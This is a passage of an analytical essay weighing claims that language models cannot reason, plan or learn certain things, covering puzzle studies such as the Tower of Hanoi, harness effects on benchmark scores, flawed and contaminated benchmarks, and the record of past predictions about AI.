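- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
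- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had no tools, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was about seven or eight disks. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".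 *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, went further and called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote".

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected, among other things, that long solutions don't fit into a model's output. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten. The table applies that estimate. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect solution for a model with an independent 1 per cent chance of error on each move.

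| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list of moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

A list of moves for 13 disks would not fit within the output limit, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list uses only 4 per cent of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short to save space. That could explain an incomplete list but not an illegal move, and with eight disks the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested puzzles with up to eight disks, and no output reached its limit of 30,000 tokens.

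The last column of the table suggests that a steady error rate could also explain part of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so an error rate of 1 per cent per move would produce a collapse at about the right size. The models would then have been slightly unreliable at every size, with no barrier at eight disks. But a steady error rate can't explain all of the results, because it would not depend on the number of disks, and Claude's first error came after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve.

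Lawsen's other objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had given models River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted the models as failing them. The revised version of their paper leaves these puzzles out. They reply that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

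*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. It used only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone over in 197 crossings. The model had more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work and no such simple pattern exists.

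On the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ruled out output length as the problem by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. Ten failures at one size are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, but consistent failures at several sizes are stronger evidence.

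Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Writing the program is a different task from carrying out its steps, and many textbooks include programs for this puzzle, but the result shows that the models could produce a correct method. According to The Decoder, an AI model wrote most of the comment, and Lawsen later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. His point about the river crossings doesn't depend on his intentions, because anyone can check it.

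### Later attempts at the same puzzles

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to a language model for every move. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of any other, and discards answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

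1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one move in a million goes wrong, so the whole solution would succeed about a third of the time. With k = 4, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time. Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

By the same formula, voting makes the right answer less likely to win when p is below one half. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 23 per cent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in Checker Jumping. They gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8 per cent on every move. In Checker Jumping it was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, and voting couldn't correct those. Asking the model to plan eight moves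 ahead when the votes disagreed helped it solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, up from 11.

Different models struggled with largely different moves. If the difficulty came from the puzzle itself, or from a limitation shared by all language models, we would expect them to fail on the same moves.

MAKER and LEAD refute the broad claim that systems built from language models can't carry out long, exact procedures. But software outside the model keeps track of the position and combines the votes, so these results don't refute what Shojaee and colleagues measured. Those measurements support the narrower claim that several reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out solutions of more than about 100 moves in one response. This was not a fixed limit for reasoning models in general, since GPT-5, released later that year, carried out more than 1,000 steps of a simpler procedure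 in a single response.

### One model, two scores

The harness can matter as much as the model. The clearest example is *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with two harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort.

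| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires the model to write down whatever it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations when they fill the available space.

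The 62.7 per cent score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same conditions, while the 99.9 per cent score shows what it can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a claim that Astra cannot do the task in principle, because success under one set of conditions is enough to refute that claim, and the network's weights were the same in both tests.

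TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports confused the two figures. Many, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already objected to Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and the oldest messages once the conversation became too long. Sol could still see its recent moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored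 48 per cent on those games. These are a developer's figures for its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion. Human players remember their plans between moves, so a harness that deletes a model's plans puts the model at a disadvantage in the comparison.

### False successes

A success proves a capability only if the test is valid. The most common problem is contamination, in which the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed possible signs of it in results from the AIME competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 problems were no harder. But the models did worse on them, perhaps because fewer of them were in the training data.

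Mistakes in a test can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Kearns lists wrong answer keys among the problems with popular benchmarks, and cites studies in which changing only the names in an arithmetic problem could shift a model's score considerably.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. If a test requires a function name that the problem never mentions, a model that has memorised the original solution will pass, but a programmer who solves the problem from its description will fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured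 coding ability.

### What makes a failure informative

A failure is better evidence of a limit if researchers know what causes it. Bai and colleagues, for example, found out why their small transformer failed to multiply and fixed the problem by adding a training task. Knowing the cause of a failure lets researchers predict where else it should occur and what should fix it, and they can test both predictions.

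Failure after fine-tuning is more informative than failure with a prompt, because unclear instructions or an unfamiliar format are less likely to be the cause. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks. Pythia, a transformer, could not solve larger ones and never got more than 93 per cent of the tokens right. Mamba, which has a recurrent design, got at least 99.75 per cent right with 12 disks, although how often it solved the whole puzzle depended on the random seed. Pythia's failure is therefore evidence about Pythia and this way of training it, but not about neural networks in general.

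A failure that persists as models grow is better evidence that a task is impossible in principle than one model's failure. Pushkin and Abbé cite a 2023 study by Press and colleagues, who asked models questions that required combining two facts. The models often knew both facts but couldn't combine them, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. A trend can still reverse, as it did with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect.

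A claim that models lack an ability that people have also needs a human baseline, from people tested on the same task under the same conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes how to run such comparisons. For the Tower of Hanoi, people would have to write out all 255 moves for eight disks with no disks in front of them, using only paper for notes. Even the Communications of the ACM article acknowledges that many people make mistakes with eight disks. If most people failed this test too, the models' failures would not be evidence that models lack a human ability, though the failures would still matter to anyone who needs all 255 moves to be correct.

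## How have past claims of impossibility fared?

Several well-known claims that neural networks cannot do something have turned out to be wrong, some within two years. Counting these cases doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong, because people remember refuted claims better than correct ones. People quote a critic for years after a model succeeds at a task the critic had ruled out, but there is nothing to report when models go on failing. Suppose 20 out of 100 claims are refuted, and people remember 90 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest. They will remember 18 refuted claims and 8 others, so sceptics will seem to be wrong 69 per cent of the time instead of 20.

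In most of the cases below, a critic named a task that models supposedly could not do and explained why, and someone later tested newer models on it. This selection leaves out vague claims and tasks that nobody retested, so the cases show how claims fail but not how often.

### Word in Context

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, reported that the model failed at Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. For "the bank of the river" and "the bank raised its fees", the answer is no. Guessing gets 50 per cent. GPT-3 got 49.4 per cent, even with 32 solved examples in its prompt, and rewording the question in several ways did not help.

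GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first of two sentences without any information from the second. Its developers wrote that this "could be a possible explanation" for its poor results on tasks that compare two pieces of text. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions, or training one to restore missing words instead of predicting the next one. Their explanation was a conjecture, and the left-to-right design does not prevent the comparison, because a model reading the second sentence can still attend to the first.

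In January 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reported results for another left-to-right model, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The model scored 51.25 per cent with one example in the prompt and 58.46 per cent with several. A guesser's score on the 638 questions typically varies by about two points, so guessing could explain the first result but not the second. However, GPT-3 had also scored 55.3 per cent on these practice questions before falling to chance on the official test.

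The clearer result came a few months later from Google's PaLM. Wei and colleagues report that its largest version, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about eight times as much as GPT-3), beat chance with a single example. Like GPT-3, PaLM read from left to right and learned by predicting the next token, so it belonged to the class of models that GPT-3's researchers had doubted.

PaLM's result showed that the task didn't require a different architecture, but architecture may still have mattered. A model based on T5, which reads its input in both directions, had scored 77.9 per cent after fine-tuning on the task. The fine-tuning may explain that score, but reading in both directions might also have reduced the computation needed to learn the task.

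GPT-3's researchers made a broader prediction that is harder to judge. They wrote that scaling up pure text prediction "is likely to hit limits", and they recommended adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. Developers later added all three, so the success of today's leading models can't show whether text prediction alone would have been enough.

### The object on the table

In a January 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that when you push a table, an object on it moves with it. He reasoned from the training data, since he believed no text explains this, and cited no test.

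Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about physical situations of this kind a year later. A text-only model had already shown similar knowledge in 2022. Asked how to get a table through a doorway that was too narrow for it, the model suggested removing the table's legs. A strict defender of the claim might object that GPT-4 hadn't learned from text alone, since it could take images as input, but that objection doesn't apply to the earlier model.

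A correct answer to LeCun's question is now weak evidence, because the interview transcript contains the answer. Variations are a better test, such as asking what happens to a ball on the table or to a cup when someone pulls away the tablecloth.

LeCun's argument assumed that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it. But people write about coffee spilling when someone bumps a table and about carrying drinks on trays, and learning what such passages have in common helps a model predict them. Gray's small transformer similarly inferred a rule's hidden result from its consequences.

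LeCun gave a more general version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. He estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes by sight. The text used to train a language model is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much, though a person would need 170,000 years to read it.

These figures measure the amount of data, not how much anyone can learn from it. What a child sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, while writers leave out most of what they saw and record what seemed worth saying. People blind from birth also learn how objects on tables behave. The comparison is a reason to expect gaps in what text can teach, but we can't use it to identify any particular fact that a model will never learn.

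### Can language models plan?

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued since 2022 that language models can't plan by themselves. His best-known statement of this is a 2024 position paper written with colleagues, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. It proposes pairing the models with separate programs that check their plans.

Much of the evidence came from Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle in Apple's study. Kambhampati's group also used a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the words for objects and actions with unrelated ones such as "attack" and "feast". The logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems but fewer than 5 per cent of the disguised ones. The group concluded that GPT-4 was relying on familiar descriptions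 of stacking blocks.

In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used a wider range of problems from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld. The table shows how many tasks three of its models solved.

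| Model | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Scorpion Maidu, one of the best conventional planning programs, solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the standard tasks and almost as well on the disguised ones. GPT-5 solved 205 standard tasks, about the same as LAMA, an older planner.

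Results on PlanBench, Kambhampati's own benchmark collection, are similar. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent without help on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. The standard deviation between the sets was only 1 percentage point, so its Mystery Blocksworld score can't have been much below 95 per cent. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent, and its scores varied much more between sets.

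Whether this refutes Kambhampati depends on which systems he meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro and o1 produce one token at a time, as GPT-4 did, and they worked without a separate planner. If his claim covers every model that works this way, it is false for these puzzles. But his group distinguishes "large reasoning models" such as o1 from ordinary language models, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, still failed every disguised task. The narrower claim that ordinary language models plan badly without written reasoning has held up in these tests.

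His proposal to combine models with other programs has also done well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* describes a system in which the language model translates a problem into a formal planning language. GPT-5.4 used this system to solve every problem in three of the four sets and over 90 per cent in the fourth. It did much worse without the system, but the system made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

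### Lists of easy mistakes

Many critics have listed simple questions that a model gets wrong. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that GPT-2 gave a total of "five trophies" when it continued a sentence about adding one trophy to two. He concluded that learning from text without built-in structure had failed so far. When GPT-3 came out, he and a co-author published a new list. In one example, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a passage in which someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

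The blogger Scott Alexander retried many of these prompts in 2022 with a later version of GPT-3. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got five to seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar question for each prompt, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data.

The test was informal, and Alexander marked the answers himself while he had a bet on a related question about image generators. OpenAI had also trained later versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the improvement didn't come from size alone. Alexander says the results show only that Marcus's examples didn't capture whatever Marcus thinks is missing, not that Marcus is wrong about intelligence in general.

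Some of the failures were questionable from the start. Marcus expected "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to continue with "English", but Americans rarely tell each other that they speak English, so the prompt tested whether a model could recognize that it was being tested. The later GPT-3 continued with "Spanish", but it answered English when Alexander asked what the first language of someone from Trenton would most likely be.

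Asking critics to commit in advance can stop them from replacing each refuted example with a new one. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) asks readers to name a limit that would change their minds if a model crossed it. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, writes that he was wrong about such limits himself. Around 2021, he was fairly sure that next-token prediction couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs or build an internal model of the world.

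He lists other proposed limits and considers several of them partly refuted. One is that a model can't do better than its training data, but language models trained on weak players' chess games have played better than anyone did in those games. He thinks the limit most likely to last is that language models can't produce new knowledge, though he finds this hard to define.

That claim is now much harder to defend, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to examine them.

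### Tests chosen because models failed them

Some benchmarks were far too hard for the models of their day. In ARC-AGI-2, from ARC Prize, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. In May 2025 the best models scored about 3 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95 per cent, though this is the company's own figure.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, and in June 2026 it released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set in September, and then solved the last remaining problem that no model had solved.

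The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections to the problems can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent, well above the earlier score of 5 per cent.

Neither organisation had said that models could never solve these problems, so the results don't refute a claim of impossibility by the test makers. They do show that a score near zero is a poor guide to the next 18 months. The results are also a biased sample, because benchmark designers look for tasks that are just out of reach and that a computer can mark, and developers then work hard to improve their scores. Progress on tasks without those features may be much slower.

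### Early sceptics and early optimists

Some sceptical claims were correct at the time. In 1966 an advisory committee to the US government reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". This remained true for decades, and today's successful machine translation doesn't contradict it, because the committee wrote only about the near future.

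The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on AI research, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judges its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" couldn't do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on hand-written symbolic rules. Later successes with neural networks refute his claims about digital computers in general, but not his claims about those methods.

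Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 40 years after that prediction. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecast for machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that would set off explosive progress in science. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed every human intellectual ability in about 1994, give or take ten years.

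Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate this early optimism. Simon's best-known line is that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but in the same passage he said that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, including ones that need flexible movement in rough surroundings. Carlini and many others quote Minsky as saying in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it, and the magazine article that quoted him contains many errors.

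Famous predictions don't represent the whole field either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said longer. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the patterns in a later collection of 65 published forecasts, because about 70 per cent of them came from three small groups of people.

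Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, but that October Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. The failure of Musk's forecast therefore wasn't evidence that cars couldn't drive themselves.

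### What experts expected

Experts have also underestimated progress. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls saying in 2009 that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He knew of no principle that ruled it out, and thought he was just being uncertain. He now believes that he put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, and so treated "nothing much will change" as if it needed no evidence.

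A comment on his post signed by Misha Belkin, the name of a well-known researcher in learning theory, goes further, saying that in 2010 the theory suggested that such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". Classical learning theory guarantees good results on new data when a model has few adjustable parts compared with the number of examples. Very large networks fall outside that guarantee, but that doesn't prove they will fail.

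The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with good track records, reported in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. In another survey that year, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That survey counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about AGI, because a model can saturate a test long before it can do the job the test is meant to represent.

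### Claims that stand or remain in dispute

Language models are still unreliable on long tasks. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This supports a claim about present systems but doesn't establish a permanent limit, since the length of task that models can manage has grown quickly.

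Independent research is another open case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both models are older than the leading ones of October 2026. The experiment shows that doing the technical work is not enough to produce research that experts accept.

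LeCun's broader claim, which he repeated in September 2026, is that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He has no doubt that machines can reach that level, and gave "an unqualified yes" to the question in his 2022 interview. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as saying that on everyday common sense and planning, language models are "just never going to get there". He makes an exception for fields where reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols, and argues that other tasks need a system that predicts the consequences of its actions.

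The planning results don't settle this, because Blocksworld is a symbolic puzzle and arguably falls under LeCun's exception. A better test would use unfamiliar physical situations in which a model has to choose actions and observe the results. It would also need a clearer definition of which systems the claim covers. If a future model learned from video and acting in the world but still produced tokens, LeCun could call it a new kind of system while his opponents called it a language model.

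### Grounds and outcomes

The table sorts the main cases by the basis for each claim. The final column shows whether the systems that succeeded belonged to the class named in the claim.

| Ground | Claim | Outcome by October 2026 | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A single-layer perceptron can't compute parity unless one detector covers the whole input (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | Stands | No, they had more layers |
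| Conjecture about architecture | GPT-3's design or training objective may explain its failure on Word in Context (2020) | PaLM succeeded without the proposed changes | Yes |
| Conjecture about method | The programming methods of the 1960s won't lead to general intelligence (Dreyfus, 1965) | Largely correct | No, they were neural networks |
| Conjecture about training data | Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table (LeCun, 2022) | Refuted in practice | Probably |
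| Conjecture about training data | A pure language model can't add three and five (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Refuted | Yes |
| Conjecture about method | Language models are no path to human-level intelligence (LeCun) | Disputed | No agreed success |
| Failed test | Language models can't plan by themselves (Kambhampati) | Refuted for formal puzzles if reasoning models count | Disputed |
| Failed test | GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail simple questions, so they lack real understanding (Marcus, 2020) | Most of the retested failures disappeared; the general claim is open | Partly, because of extra training |
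| Failed test, no claim of impossibility | Models score near zero on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | Scores rose above 90 per cent | Not applicable |
| Trend or judgement | Machines will soon match people (Simon, Good, Minsky) | Wrong about the dates | Not applicable |
| Trend or judgement | AI progress will be slower than it has been (median expert) | Too low on recent benchmarks | Not applicable |
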